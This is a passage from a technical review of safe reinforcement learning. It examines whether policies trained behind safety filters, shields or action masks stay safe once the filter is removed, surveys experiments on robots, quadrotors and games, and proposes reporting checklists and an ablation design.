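Masking needs its own entry in the record. Krasowski and colleagues describe how it changes deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of every available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. During training, the algorithm estimates the next state's value by taking the maximum over safe actions only. The network still produces a value for each forbidden action, but the agent never takes that action in that state, so it gets no experience there to correct the value. Once the mask is off, the agent picks the action with the highest value of all, which may be one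 it has never tried in that state.

### How large the penalty is

Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the intervention penalty for later work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied it in a simulated task where a small quadrotor must fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. They used PPO, stored the proposed action, and deducted a weight times the squared size of each correction from the reward. Each setting had five training seeds and the same 100 starting states. The maximum return was 250.

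Their main comparisons keep the filter on, but they also report the return without it:

| Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the four settings perform similarly, and a weight of 1 is best by a small margin. But the policies with that weight lose 85% of their return when the filter is removed, so an engineer who chose the weight by filter-on performance would have picked a policy that could not fly the course without the filter.

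A penalty weight of 10 preserved the average return when the filter was removed, but the spread rose from 14 to 50, so some flights went much worse than others. The return also doesn't measure safety. Without the filter, every approach in the study violated the constraints, and larger penalty weights reduced the violations but didn't eliminate them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even after training with a penalty.

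The number 10 is meaningful only within this task, because it depends on the units of the action, the reward per step and how often the filter acts. The total deduction in a typical episode, reported alongside the task reward, is easier to compare across studies.

### A set-up designed for removal

Filtered training usually gives no guarantee for the policy alone, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) also notes. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proved that one training set-up can do better under certain conditions. Their method, SAILR, has a backup policy μ and a function Q(s, a). The function estimates the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on. SAILR intervenes when the proposed action is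 riskier than the backup policy's own choice by more than a threshold η:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

The backup policy then takes over, but the learner treats the intervention as the end of the episode. It stores the proposed action, a reward of −1 and a final state in which it can receive no further reward, but nothing the backup policy does afterwards. Wagener and colleagues call the resulting task a surrogate problem. It is identical to the original task except that every blocked action ends the episode with this penalty, and any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used to solve it.

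For the agent at the wall, proposals of 0.6 and 2.0 would both end the episode, so both would still earn the same reward. A proposal of 0.5 would keep all the future reward. Once the policy's proposals come near the limit, PPO's random noise lets the policy find the difference in reward between staying within the limit and exceeding it.

The argument for safety without interventions runs as follows. In the surrogate problem, a blocked action is always worse than some permitted one, so the best policy never proposes a blocked action. The filter then never has to act, and switching it off changes nothing. A policy that is slightly worse than the best may still propose some blocked actions, but each one costs it reward, so the shortfall in reward limits how often this can happen. Apart from a cap that matters only for very large errors, the bound for the policy running alone is

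failure probability ≤ Q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting state. σ measures how far Q may be too optimistic at each step, and ε is the policy's shortfall in total reward on the surrogate problem. The failure probability is discounted, so a failure at step t is weighted by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always fails at step 200 has a discounted failure probability of 0.13.

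Wagener and colleagues assume that an unsafe state ends the task and yields no further reward. The backup policy must be safe from the starting states but need not be safe from every state. The set of blocked actions must also be "partial", meaning that every state with a blocked action also has a permitted one. Their rule ensures this when η is not negative, because it always allows the action with the lowest estimated risk. Without this property, an agent can collect reward on its way to a state where every action is blocked and lose only one point there.

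The bound guarantees little unless ε and η are very small. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted total can reach 100. If the best policy on the surrogate problem earns 60 and training finds one that earns 59.4, that policy is within 1% of the best, but ε is 0.6 and the bound on the failure probability is above 60%. A threshold of η = 0.01 would by itself raise the bound to 1. The best possible return is unknown for most tasks, so ε is too. The theorem gives a good reason to expect safe behaviour from SAILR, but the filter-off test is still needed to check whether a particular policy is safe.

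Wagener and colleagues ran that test on two simulated robots, with PPO as the learner. One, a point-like robot, earned reward for following a circle at high speed but had to stay in a region smaller than the circle. Its backup policy was to brake. Over ten random seeds, their method, SAILR, had fewer safety violations during training than three standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning, and it also performed better after training, with interventions turned off.

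The second robot, a two-legged runner known as the half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. Wagener and colleagues compared two intervention rules over eight seeds: a simple check on the predicted height after the proposed action, and a rule that planned several steps ahead. The simple check allowed no violations in training, but policies trained with it were consistently unsafe once the interventions stopped, while those trained with the planning rule were consistently safe.

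Wagener and colleagues think the simple check was probably not partial, because by the time the next step would take the body out of range, there may have been no action that could prevent it. Both rules imposed the same penalty and stored the same kind of record, so the difference came from when the filter acted and which alternative actions it left available.

### Whether later studies agree

No later study appears to have repeated Hamilton and colleagues' full comparison. The closest in subject, *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), also used ten seeds and stored the proposed action, but it evaluated each policy only in the set-up it had trained in. Policies with the filter broke a constraint 0.2% of the time, against 4.7% for policies that trained and ran without one. The filtered craft also used 46% more fuel. Because no run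 removed the filter after training, the results don't show whether the policy or the filter's corrections caused the extra fuel use, or how safe the policy would have been alone.

Studies of single parts of the set-up, including the quadrotor results and those of Yang and colleagues with a CBF filter, suggest that an intervention penalty can reduce dependence on the filter. The penalised Snake agents in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* are a counterexample. The use of a penalty is therefore worth recording, but it does not by itself assure safety.

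How long the interventions continue may also matter. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that guides a robot arm during training and normally stops intervening once a set criterion is met. When the interventions continued to the end of training, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to either over-reliance on the corrections or needless recoveries, which the system triggered when it misclassified small movements as a lack of progress. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes.

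### What to write down

A report of a filter-off test should state:

- the type of filter, how it decides that an action is unsafe, how many steps ahead it looks, and how often it runs. In the spacecraft-inspection study, the policy chose an action every ten seconds and the filter could correct it every second.
- any violations that the filter let through in training. The quadrotor's filter treated its limits as slightly flexible, and about 0.2% of training steps broke them.
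- the full record that the learner stored after an intervention: the action, the reward, the next state, and whether the episode ended. For a masked policy, this includes how the algorithm treated the values of forbidden actions.
- every penalty, with its trigger, formula and weight, and its typical total per episode beside the reward for the task.
- the learning algorithm and its settings, whether each set-up had its own tuning, and whether the filter was on during that tuning.
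- the starting states and the rules for ending an episode. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues started filtered training only from states that the filter had certified as safe.
- when the filter was active, whether it faded out, and how long training continued afterwards.
- the number and average size of interventions near the end of training. A filter that acts on almost every step is controlling the system itself.
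- the number of training seeds, and the rule for choosing which saved policy to test.
- any difference between the filter in training and the filter in the filter-on evaluation. The quadrotor's filter considered one future action of the policy in training and two in evaluation.

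## Choosing a benchmark on which the test is informative

On the pendulum task in Hamilton and colleagues' study, PPO policies trained behind the filter on their own proposed actions performed just as well without it, but PPO policies trained without a filter balanced the pendulum equally well. The filter never intervened on any of these policies in the final evaluation, so switching it off could not change their behaviour. The result shows that PPO can learn to balance this pendulum, but it is little evidence on whether training behind a filter makes a policy depend on it.

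The task makes safety easy. The reward for each step is

5 − (θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

where θ is the angle from upright, ω the angular speed and u the motor's torque. The reward is therefore highest at the point furthest from the 1-radian limit. For PPO, Hamilton and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learner ignored any reward it would lose by letting the pendulum fall, and the current step's reward was still enough to teach balance. The motor is also strong. In the worst starting state, the pendulum leans 0.8 radians and moves outwards at 1 radian per second. Gravity accelerates it outwards at about 11 radians per second squared, but the motor can push back at 45. One step of 0.05 seconds at full torque turns it around.

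Failing a task as easy as the pendulum is more informative than passing it. The PPO policies that stored executed actions fell without the filter, so the pendulum can expose a badly trained policy. SAC policies trained with the filter and no penalty lasted an average of 199.807 steps when the filter was removed (standard deviation 6.10). A single fall after seven steps in 1,000 episodes would produce exactly those figures, and one fall is too little evidence for a conclusion.

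Passing the test is stronger evidence of safety if the filter acted often during training, the task reward pulls the policy towards the constraint, the policy can stay safe from every starting state, and the violation count does not depend on the filter's rule.

### A filter that cannot enforce its constraint

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC policies behind a CBF filter that does not need the system's equations of motion. It relies on a Koopman model, which adds extra features to the state so that a linear formula, fitted to recorded data, can predict the next state. The filter accepts an action if the predicted next value of h is at least

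(1 − η)h + ρ

where h is the current value, η is 0.9, and ρ is a margin for prediction errors, set at the 95th percentile of the model's errors on separate data. The policy also incurs a penalty in its training loss for proposing actions that break this condition.

The table compares these policies, running with their filter, to SAC policies that had no filter. CartPole is a pole balanced on a moving cart, and Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots.

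| Task | Constraint | ρ | Steps in violation, no filter → filter | Cost per episode, no filter → filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | cart position | 0.0009 | 23.0% → 0% | 9.6 → 9.6 |
| CartPole, tracking | cart position | 0.0009 | 35.0% → 0% | 28.4 → 23.9 |
| Quadrotor, hovering | minimum altitude | 0.0013 | 0.6% → 0.4% | 1.6 → 1.3 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | minimum altitude | 0.0013 | 12.5% → 0.4% | 31.4 → 32.3 |
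| Walker | forward speed | 0.698 | 77.8% → 37.0% | 778 → 66 |
| HalfCheetah | forward speed | 1.782 | 97.9% → 82.8% | 979 → 191 |

Kushwaha and Biron call the filter "structurally inactive" on the two running robots. When a foot hits the ground, the robot's speed changes abruptly in a way the linear model cannot predict, which makes ρ large. They give two reasons why a large ρ disables the filter. The reason that fits their formula better is that often no available action can meet the condition, and the filter is built to relax the condition when that happens. Their formula does not support the other reason, that any action satisfies the condition once the robot is far above the speed limit. On Walker, h is the limit minus the speed, and its lowest value was −7.81. The condition then requires a predicted h of at least 0.1 × (−7.81) + 0.698 = −0.08, so the robot would have to lose almost all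 its excess speed in one step.

These robots were often over the limit even with the filter on, so a filter-off test would compare two similar situations. A policy might do little worse without its filter, which could be mistaken for internalised safety. Any improvement over plain SAC might also come from the penalty in the loss rather than from the filter. Kushwaha and Biron attribute a 70% fall in HalfCheetah's return to that penalty.

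A filter can also be inactive because the action hardly affects the quantity its rule constrains. A quadrotor's thrust changes its vertical acceleration immediately but its altitude only later, so a one-step rule about altitude alone gives the filter almost nothing to correct. When Kushwaha and Biron added vertical speed to the barrier, the action's effect on the barrier grew 40-fold.

### A reward that pulls towards the constraint

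The two quadrotor tasks use the same vehicle and the same altitude limit. Without a filter, SAC broke the limit on 0.6% of steps when hovering and on 12.5% when following a path. Flying near the limit does little to help a policy hover, so passing the hovering test with the filter removed would be weak evidence that the policy is safe on its own.

Two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robots with safety constraints, differ in a similar way. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* used both with a small car. In "Circle", the car gets more reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall, and seeking more reward makes it more likely to hit the wall. In "Goal", the car drives to a fixed point among pillars, and from many starting positions the shortest route already avoids them. Circle is therefore better for a filter-off test.

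For robot teams, the number of robots affects how informative the test is. Gadipudi and colleagues compared their own method with a multi-robot version of Yang and colleagues' CBF-RL method, running both without a filter. With one robot that set its own velocity directly, each method collided in 0.3% of episodes. With three robots that had momentum, and four obstacles, their method collided in 8.3% of episodes and the CBF-RL version in 67.3%. In this harder task, the robots start on a circle with their goals on the opposite side, so every direct route passes through the centre.

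The pull toward unsafe behavior may appear only late in training. After 150,000 steps on Walker, every version of Kushwaha and Biron's filter looked safe because the robot had not yet learned to run fast. Differences between the versions emerged later in the million-step run, as the robot sped up. A low violation count can also come from a policy that hardly does anything, so task success should be reported alongside it. With η = 0.7, the filter overrode Walker's policy on 85% of steps and violations fell to 6.7%, but the return fell from about 2,600 to 26.

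### Starting states that allow a safe outcome

Some violations are unavoidable, whatever the policy does. The robots with momentum in Gadipudi and colleagues' simulation have a top speed of 2 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so stopping from full speed takes about 2²/(2 × 6) = 0.33 metres. A robot that starts 0.2 metres from an obstacle, heading straight for it at full speed, will hit it. Such starts raise every policy's violation count and make good and bad policies look more alike.

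In a small grid world, a researcher can calculate which starts are safe. The shielding tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* computes the lowest probability of an eventual violation for every state and action. One of the paper's grids has a slippery floor, and the agent may slide towards lava. Shielded agents still had a few violations there because the shield allowed actions with a risk of up to 1% or 0.1%, depending on the setting. The number of violations with the filter off should therefore be compared with the number with it on, rather than with zero.

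Running the filter also shows how much of the task is achievable. In the scenes with four obstacles, Gadipudi and colleagues' filter brought only 95% of the robots to their goals, so a policy that gets 93% there without the filter is close to that level.

### A violation count that does not use the filter's rule

Kushwaha and Biron count a violation whenever the filter's own h is negative. For the quadrotor, h is a weighted sum of the height above the minimum altitude and the vertical speed. A quadrotor above the minimum can therefore count as unsafe if it is descending quickly, and one below the minimum can count as safe if it is climbing quickly.

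In their results, the cost of every unfiltered policy on Walker and HalfCheetah is 1,000 times its violation rate, as it would be if cost counted the violating steps in a 1,000-step episode. The filtered policies do not fit this pattern: on HalfCheetah, a cost of 191 would mean violations on 19% of steps, but the reported rate is 82.8%. On CartPole balancing, the filter appears to remove every violation, yet the cost is 9.6 with or without it. The lowest h reported for that task is about 1.94, which is impossible if h is the cart's distance in metres from limits of ±0.2. Violations may therefore have been measured against a much looser limit, so their absence is weak evidence that the filter worked.

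Kushwaha and Biron also write that the CartPole policy has internalised the constraint, because the filter corrected only about 0.02% of its tracking actions. That is a reason to test the policy with the filter off, but they report no such test.

Gadipudi and colleagues distinguish breaking the filter's rule from causing a collision. Their filter keeps the centres of two robots at least 0.5 metres apart, but the robots touch only at 0.3 metres, so a policy that brings them to 0.4 metres breaks the rule without causing a collision. Counts of rule violations and collisions are both useful, but only the collision count is independent of the filter's margin.

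### A check to run first

Before the main experiment, a researcher can train a few policies with the filter and a few without it. During training, they should log the filter's interventions per step in the first and last tenth of the run. After training, they should run the unfiltered policies, still without the filter, from the same starting states and measure how often they break the constraint.

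| Interventions, early | Interventions, late | Violations, no filter in training | What a filter-off test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| many | few | many | a pass is good evidence of internalised safety |
| many | many | many | failure is likely, and the test will measure how bad it is |
| many | few | almost none | a pass is expected, since the task reward alone teaches safety |
| few | few | almost none | a pass means almost nothing |
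| few | few | many | the filter may be missing violations, so inspect it first |

If the filter makes no late interventions, the policy may have learned the constraint, or the constraint may never have mattered on that task. The results of unfiltered policies distinguish these cases. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, the unfiltered policies had no violations. In two-dimensional docking, unfiltered PPO policies broke the speed limit on 132 of the 261 steps in an average episode, leaving plenty of room to detect a difference.

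Suppose policies trained without a filter have a violation in 1% of episodes. If a policy trained with a filter is no safer than these once its filter is removed, it still has a 37% chance of completing 100 test episodes without a violation, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If the violation rate is 50% instead, that chance is practically zero.

A masked policy has no interventions to count, but the researcher can instead record how often it would have preferred a forbidden action without the mask. The library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also offers a shield that acts after the policy, so the researcher can observe interventions directly.

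### The main benchmark families

| Benchmark | Typical constraint | What it supplies for a filter | Does a violation end the episode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | walls, obstacles, speed limits | a simulator, but no equations of motion | not normally; researchers can add this |
| safe-control-gym | limits on position or altitude | equations of motion and explicit constraints | not in Kushwaha and Biron's runs |
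| Spacecraft docking | speed limit that tightens as the craft gets closer | four ready-made filters in Hamilton and colleagues' study | a crash does; speeding does not |
| MiniGridSafe | lava, capture by another agent | a model from which software computes a shield | not stated |
| Multi-robot navigation | contact with robots, obstacles or walls | a CBF filter in Gadipudi and colleagues' study | no |

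Safety Gymnasium makes results easy to compare with other work, but the researcher has to build the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* uses one learned from simulation. A version that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations. Another version, which simulated the car's next moves and checked that it could still stop, allowed none. Researchers should choose the type of filter before training, because a filter that allows violations exposes the policy to some of the harm the filter is meant to prevent.

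Safe-control-gym covers simple systems such as CartPole and small quadrotors. Its equations of motion make an accurate filter easier to build, but the hovering result shows that an accurate filter on an easy task is not enough to make the test informative. Docking has ready-made filters and two separate measures of failure, speeding and crashing.

MiniGridSafe, the set of grid worlds in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, generates the shield's model from the environment, so the model matches the environment by construction. In other grid worlds, researchers often have to write that model by hand. Unfiltered agents kept breaking the constraint on both of MiniGridSafe's demonstration tasks, the slippery grid and one with a patrolling opponent, so both would pass that part of the check. However, the shield calculation lists every state separately, which limits it to small environments.

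Multi-robot navigation comes closest to giving a practical reason to remove the filter, because a joint filter takes a lot of computation when the team is large. Goal completion alone doesn't show whether a policy is safe on this benchmark, since a collision does not end the episode. Gadipudi and colleagues' SAC policies almost always collided, yet every robot reached its goal.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* is one of two 2026 studies of language models that come close to a filter-off test. It placed a shield around models that used tools in a test file system. Without the shield, some models were never unsafe and one was unsafe in 84.7% of episodes. The shield was built from a scripted agent's logs, and the models had not been trained with it in place. The difference between runs with and without it therefore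 measures how much safety the shield adds, not whether the models had come to depend on it.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a chat model with safety instructions in its prompt and tested it without them. The trained model gave unsafe responses 9.9% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the original model. The instructions are not strictly a filter, because they change the model's input and do not block its output. Latif and colleagues add that their test does not isolate the effect of removing the instructions, because the runs with and without them also used different questions and sampling settings.

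### Average budgets and strict limits

Many Safety Gymnasium studies allow a budget of violations. The policy maximises its reward while keeping the expected total cost per episode below a limit d:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here c_t is the cost of step t, often 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* is stricter and requires the probability of never entering a failure state to be exactly 1.

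The two rules can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget allows an average of 25 violating steps per episode. Policy A breaks the constraint on one step of every episode. Policy B is safe in 49 of every 50 episodes but breaks the constraint on every step of the other one. A averages 1 violating step per episode and B averages 20, so both meet the budget, and A ranks higher. Under the strict rule, A fails in every episode and B fails in 2%, so B ranks higher.

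Comparing a per-step violation rate with a per-episode collision rate requires data from the individual episodes, because neither rate can be calculated from the other. On Walker, a method that adjusts its penalty during training to meet a cost budget reduced violations to 3.3% of steps, compared with 37.0% for Kushwaha and Biron's filter. The 3.3% could come from a short violation in every episode or a long one in a few. Ending episodes at the first violation also makes results harder to compare, because an episode's total cost is then at most 1 and every policy meets a budget of 25.

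### Equal starting states and equal tuning

Each of the flaws that Hamilton and colleagues found in earlier comparisons can also distort a filter-off test. The simplest is giving one group easier starting states. If filtered policies train only from states that the filter has certified, while unfiltered policies train from a wider range, the unfiltered policies have a harder task and may start in states from which no policy could stay safe. Both groups need the same starting states in training and evaluation.

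A benchmark can also be flawed in how it handles what follows a violation. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish breaking a speed limit, which a vehicle can correct, from crashing, which it usually cannot. They end the episode after a crash so that policies don't have to learn how to continue from one.

Ending the episode at a violation also affects learning. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the unfiltered SAC policies lost all later reward when this happened, and their violations became rarer during training. Ending the episode discourages violations only if continuing would bring more reward than stopping. A policy that mostly receives negative rewards can do better by ending the episode quickly, so Hamilton and colleagues added a constant 5 to the pendulum's reward.

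Unequal tuning is harder to spot. Kushwaha and Biron designed a barrier for each environment and tried several filter settings on Walker, but they kept the penalty weight at 1 throughout for their comparison method, which used a simple violation penalty. That method still had violations on fewer Walker steps than the filter did (13.1% against 37.0%). The filter seemed to win easily on the CartPole tasks, but a better-chosen penalty weight might have narrowed the gap. In a fair comparison, every method gets the same number of tuning runs, and those runs are evaluated with the filter off.

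## Choosing the policies to compare

Yang and colleagues trained a robot with a filter and an intervention penalty, and it kept a 92.7% success rate when the filter was removed. A policy trained with the same penalty but no filter succeeded 91.9% of the time, so the filter may not explain the first result. The task reward, the penalty and the filter could each have taught the robot to avoid obstacles, and training behind the filter could even have made it worse at this. A single filter-off test can't separate these causes. For that, a researcher needs several groups of policies whose training differs in one respect at a time.

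### Four ways to train, two ways to run

The basic design compares four groups of policies, which differ in whether a filter corrects their actions during training and whether the training reward includes a penalty for unsafe proposals. The groups are plain (neither), filter-only, penalty-only and combined. All four use the same task, learning algorithm, starting states, tuning budget and number of training seeds. After training, each frozen policy runs once with the filter on and once with it off, giving eight results across the four groups.

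| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the finished policy need its filter? | filter-only: on minus off |
| Would the filter help a policy that never trained with it? | plain: on minus off |
| Did training behind the filter teach safety? | filter off: filter-only minus plain |
| Did the penalty teach safety by itself? | filter off: penalty-only minus plain |
| Did the filter add anything to the penalty? | filter off: combined minus penalty-only |
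| Did the penalty make up for what filtered training left out? | filter off: combined minus filter-only |
| If the filter will stay on, is it worth training with it? | filter on: filter-only minus plain |

Hamilton and colleagues' plain docking policies also did worse without a filter, so a researcher should subtract the plain group's drop to find the part specific to filtered training:

(filter-only on − filter-only off) − (plain on − plain off)

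Studies leave out the penalty-only group, or define it differently, more often than any other group. In the cleanest design, the filter computes the correction it would make at each step and the learner loses reward according to that correction, but the environment executes the original proposal. The penalty-only and combined groups then share a penalty formula and weight, and differ only in whether the correction takes effect. If the penalty-only group is instead penalised for actual violations, the two groups also differ in what is penalised. The docking study has all eight results, but its violation penalty was at least a hundred times larger than its intervention penalty. Where penalised policies trained with the filter docked less often without it than those trained unfiltered, either the filter or the smaller penalty could be the reason.

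The plain and penalty-only groups have to make real mistakes during training, so in most cases they can train only in simulation.

### Adding a filter to a policy that never had one

A filter can lower a plain policy's return, but researchers often skip the filter-on run for the plain group, perhaps because they expect the filter to help. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that the filter lowered their plain quadrotor policies' return from 222.1 to 200.2, while their filtered policies with a penalty weight of 1 scored 183 points higher with the filter than without it. The return measures how closely the quadrotor follows its figure-of-eight course. Because the course runs slightly beyond the position limits, a filter that enforces those limits must lower the return of a policy that follows the course perfectly.

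The filtered policies also had a penalty and started every training episode from a state certified as safe, while the plain policies had neither. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained all eight combinations of filter, penalty and safe starts, but they report returns with the filter off only for policies trained with all three or none. The 183-point difference therefore reflects the combined effect of all three.

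*Turning Safety into Competence* adds its filter to policies trained with other safety methods, in a game where two four-legged robots compete to reach a line. In the symmetric version of the game, the filter raised the share of episodes without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In an attack-and-defence version, it cut one method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer, because these policies kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. A policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games in that version. These results are good evidence for training with a filter that will stay on, but they don't show what happens when the filter is removed, because the policy trained with it was never run without it.

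When the filter is on, a policy trained without it can be riskier to run on hardware than one fine-tuned to work with it. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot reach past a basketball with a CBF filter active. A policy trained without the filter thrashed so violently that operators stopped five of its ten trials, while a version fine-tuned to work with the filter completed all ten. With a second base policy, operators didn't have to stop either version.

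The same study shows why every group needs the same observations. If an obstacle may lie just left or just right of the hand's path, and the policy's inputs are identical in both cases, the policy cannot learn from any penalty which way to move. In simulation with the filter on, policies fine-tuned behind the filter violated a constraint 19.3% of the time. Adding penalties lowered this to 15.5%, adding information about the nearest constraint lowered it to 5.0%, and adding both lowered it to 1.7%. A researcher who gives extra inputs only to the combined group could easily mistake their effect for the penalty's.

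### The snake game

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes three of the four groups, each run with and without the shield. In the paper's game, two snakes move through a maze of corridors. A snake wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, or by cutting its opponent off so that it crashes. The shield blocks turns whose collision risk exceeds a threshold.

The final policies come from the version of the game that rewards reckless play. The agent earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie, apart from any intervention penalty. Könighofer and colleagues trained each policy for 270,000 steps, then ran it for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

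| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| shield and penalty, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| shield and penalty, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 184 |

The best and worst policies are only 19 wins apart with the shield on, but 172 apart with it off. The plain policy, which was trained without a shield, leads when the shield is off. The filter-only policy lost 208 wins when its shield was removed and the plain policy lost 43, so 165 of the filter-only policy's lost wins reflect dependence specific to shielded training. Adding the penalty at the same threshold recovered 78 wins, which left the combined policy 94 wins behind the plain one with the shield off.

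The shield in the filter-on games always used the 1% threshold. The policy in the last row therefore ran with a stricter shield than the one it had trained with, so the 184 in that row doesn't measure how much the policy depends on its own shield.

The experiment did not include a penalty-only agent, which would lose 100 points for a risky turn but could still take it. Without one, we can't tell whether the penalty taught the agent little or taught it a good deal but was outweighed by the shield's blocking. The second is plausible because a penalty-only agent would also experience the crashes.

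Wins are an imperfect measure of safety. With the shield on, no agent lost through a collision, so in the 87 games the plain policy didn't win, the opponent finished its apples first. With the shield off, the 130 games it didn't win could include crashes, ties and games in which the opponent finished first. The average rewards don't show how many of each there were, because they don't quite match the stated scoring. For the policy in the last row, 741 wins and 259 defeats would average 48.2 points before counting any apples, but the reported average is 45.05.

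Könighofer and colleagues plot collisions separately for the shield-free games they ran at intervals during training. In these games, agents trained without a shield crashed less often than those trained with one. The same was true of a more conservative agent, which earned nothing for cutting off its opponent. For that agent, the penalty with the 1% threshold led to clearly fewer crashes than the other shielded set-ups, but still more than training without a shield. The collision counts therefore support the same conclusion as the wins.

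A simpler agent in the same paper shows how much a filter-on comparison can differ from a filter-off one. With the shield in place, the policy trained with it won 96 of 100 games, and the policy trained without it won 54. Neither policy could have learned to avoid the other snake, though, because the only feature this agent used was its distance to the next apple.

### How the CBF-RL penalty works

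CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues' method, combines a filter with a penalty built from the same barrier function h. As before, v is the proposed velocity, a is the gradient of h, and the filter requires a·v ≥ b. Let v_safe be the velocity after correction. In the navigation task, the penalty added to the reward at each step is

100 × [min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/0.25) − 1]

The "min" term is zero for a safe proposal and otherwise falls in proportion to how much the proposal violates the condition. The exponential term is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows.

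Take the robot from the first worked example, 0.5 metres from an obstacle with a permitted approach speed of 1 metre per second.

| Proposed approach speed | "Min" part | Exponential part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 m/s | −0.1 | −0.04 | −14 |
| 3.0 m/s | −2 | −1.00 | −300 |
| 5.0 m/s | −4 | −1.00 | −500 |

The filter executes all four proposals at 1 metre per second, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The exponential part alone would barely distinguish the two fastest, because it is almost flat for large corrections. The "min" part gives the penalty a slope at every unsafe speed.

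These penalties are large compared with the other rewards. The robot earns up to 20 points per step for moving straight towards the goal at full speed, and loses only 1 point for hitting an obstacle or wall. The plain policy probably loses more than 1 point by crashing, because the progress reward applies only while the robot is active, but the direct penalty is still weak. A heavier penalty might have raised the plain policy's success rate, so some of the improvement that Yang and colleagues report could come from comparing CBF-RL with an easy baseline.

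### How much of the safety came from the filter

Yang and colleagues list 12 variants. They trained each of the four groups with and without random disturbances to the robot's motion. They ran the filter-only and combined policies with the filter on and off, but the plain and penalty-only policies only without it, which gives six results with disturbances and six without. The table shows the share of 1,000 random environments in which the robot reached its goal when there were no disturbances.

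| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| plain | not run | 51.4% |
| filter-only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| penalty-only | not run | 91.9% |
| combined | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did 41.3 points better than the one from plain training. Adding the penalty first gained 40.5 points, and then adding the filter gained another 0.8. In the opposite order, adding the filter alone made the policy 12.7 points worse, and then adding the penalty gained 54.0. Either way, almost all the safety that remains once the filter is removed comes from the penalty. The filter's 0.8 points amount to eight environments in a thousand, which may be chance.

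The barrier function is still useful, because the penalty is computed from it and needs the filter's correction as an input. The policy learned from the filter's calculations, and applying the corrections added little. The corrections did make training safer and faster, as both filtered groups avoided violations and converged sooner than the other two. That could justify a filter for a robot that has to learn on real hardware, even if the final policy is no safer.

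The evidence for training with the filter is somewhat stronger when the robot's motion is disturbed. Yang and colleagues added random noise to the robot's velocity, scaled to 20% of its top speed. Without a filter, the combined policy succeeded in 91.7% of environments and the penalty-only policy in 87.6%. This 4.1-point gap is the strongest sign in the study that correcting actions during training has a lasting benefit. But Yang and colleagues report no spread across training seeds, so one unusually good or bad training run could have produced the gap.

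The two missing results matter too. If the penalty-only policy also reached about 99% with the filter on, training with the filter would barely raise the success rate for an engineer who planned to keep it. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) made a similar comparison that included a base policy with a filter added after training. Among 20 obstacles, the base policy succeeded in 80.6% of runs alone and 89.2% with a run-time CBF filter. A CBF-RL policy succeeded in 84.4% alone and 90.2% with the filter. CBF-RL training therefore raised the success rate by 3.8 percentage points without the filter and 1.0 with it. The base policy was much stronger than Yang and colleagues' plain policy, which left less room for improvement.

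Yang and colleagues also tested CBF-RL on a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1, with no run-time filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed stairs indoors and outdoors. On stairs 0.3 metres high, the combined policy climbed up and down, while a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet and stumbled. A combined policy can therefore work without its filter outside simulation. But no filter-only or penalty-only policy ran on the robot, so these tests can't show which part of the training was responsible. The stair-climbing reward also included a changed target for foot height and a penalty on foot forces, and it is unclear whether the comparison policy had these too.

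*HULK* (2026) later adopted the full method, training a humanoid with a CBF-RL filter and penalty and removing both for deployment. It notes that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's ideal guarantee.

### What "without the filter" means in an ablation

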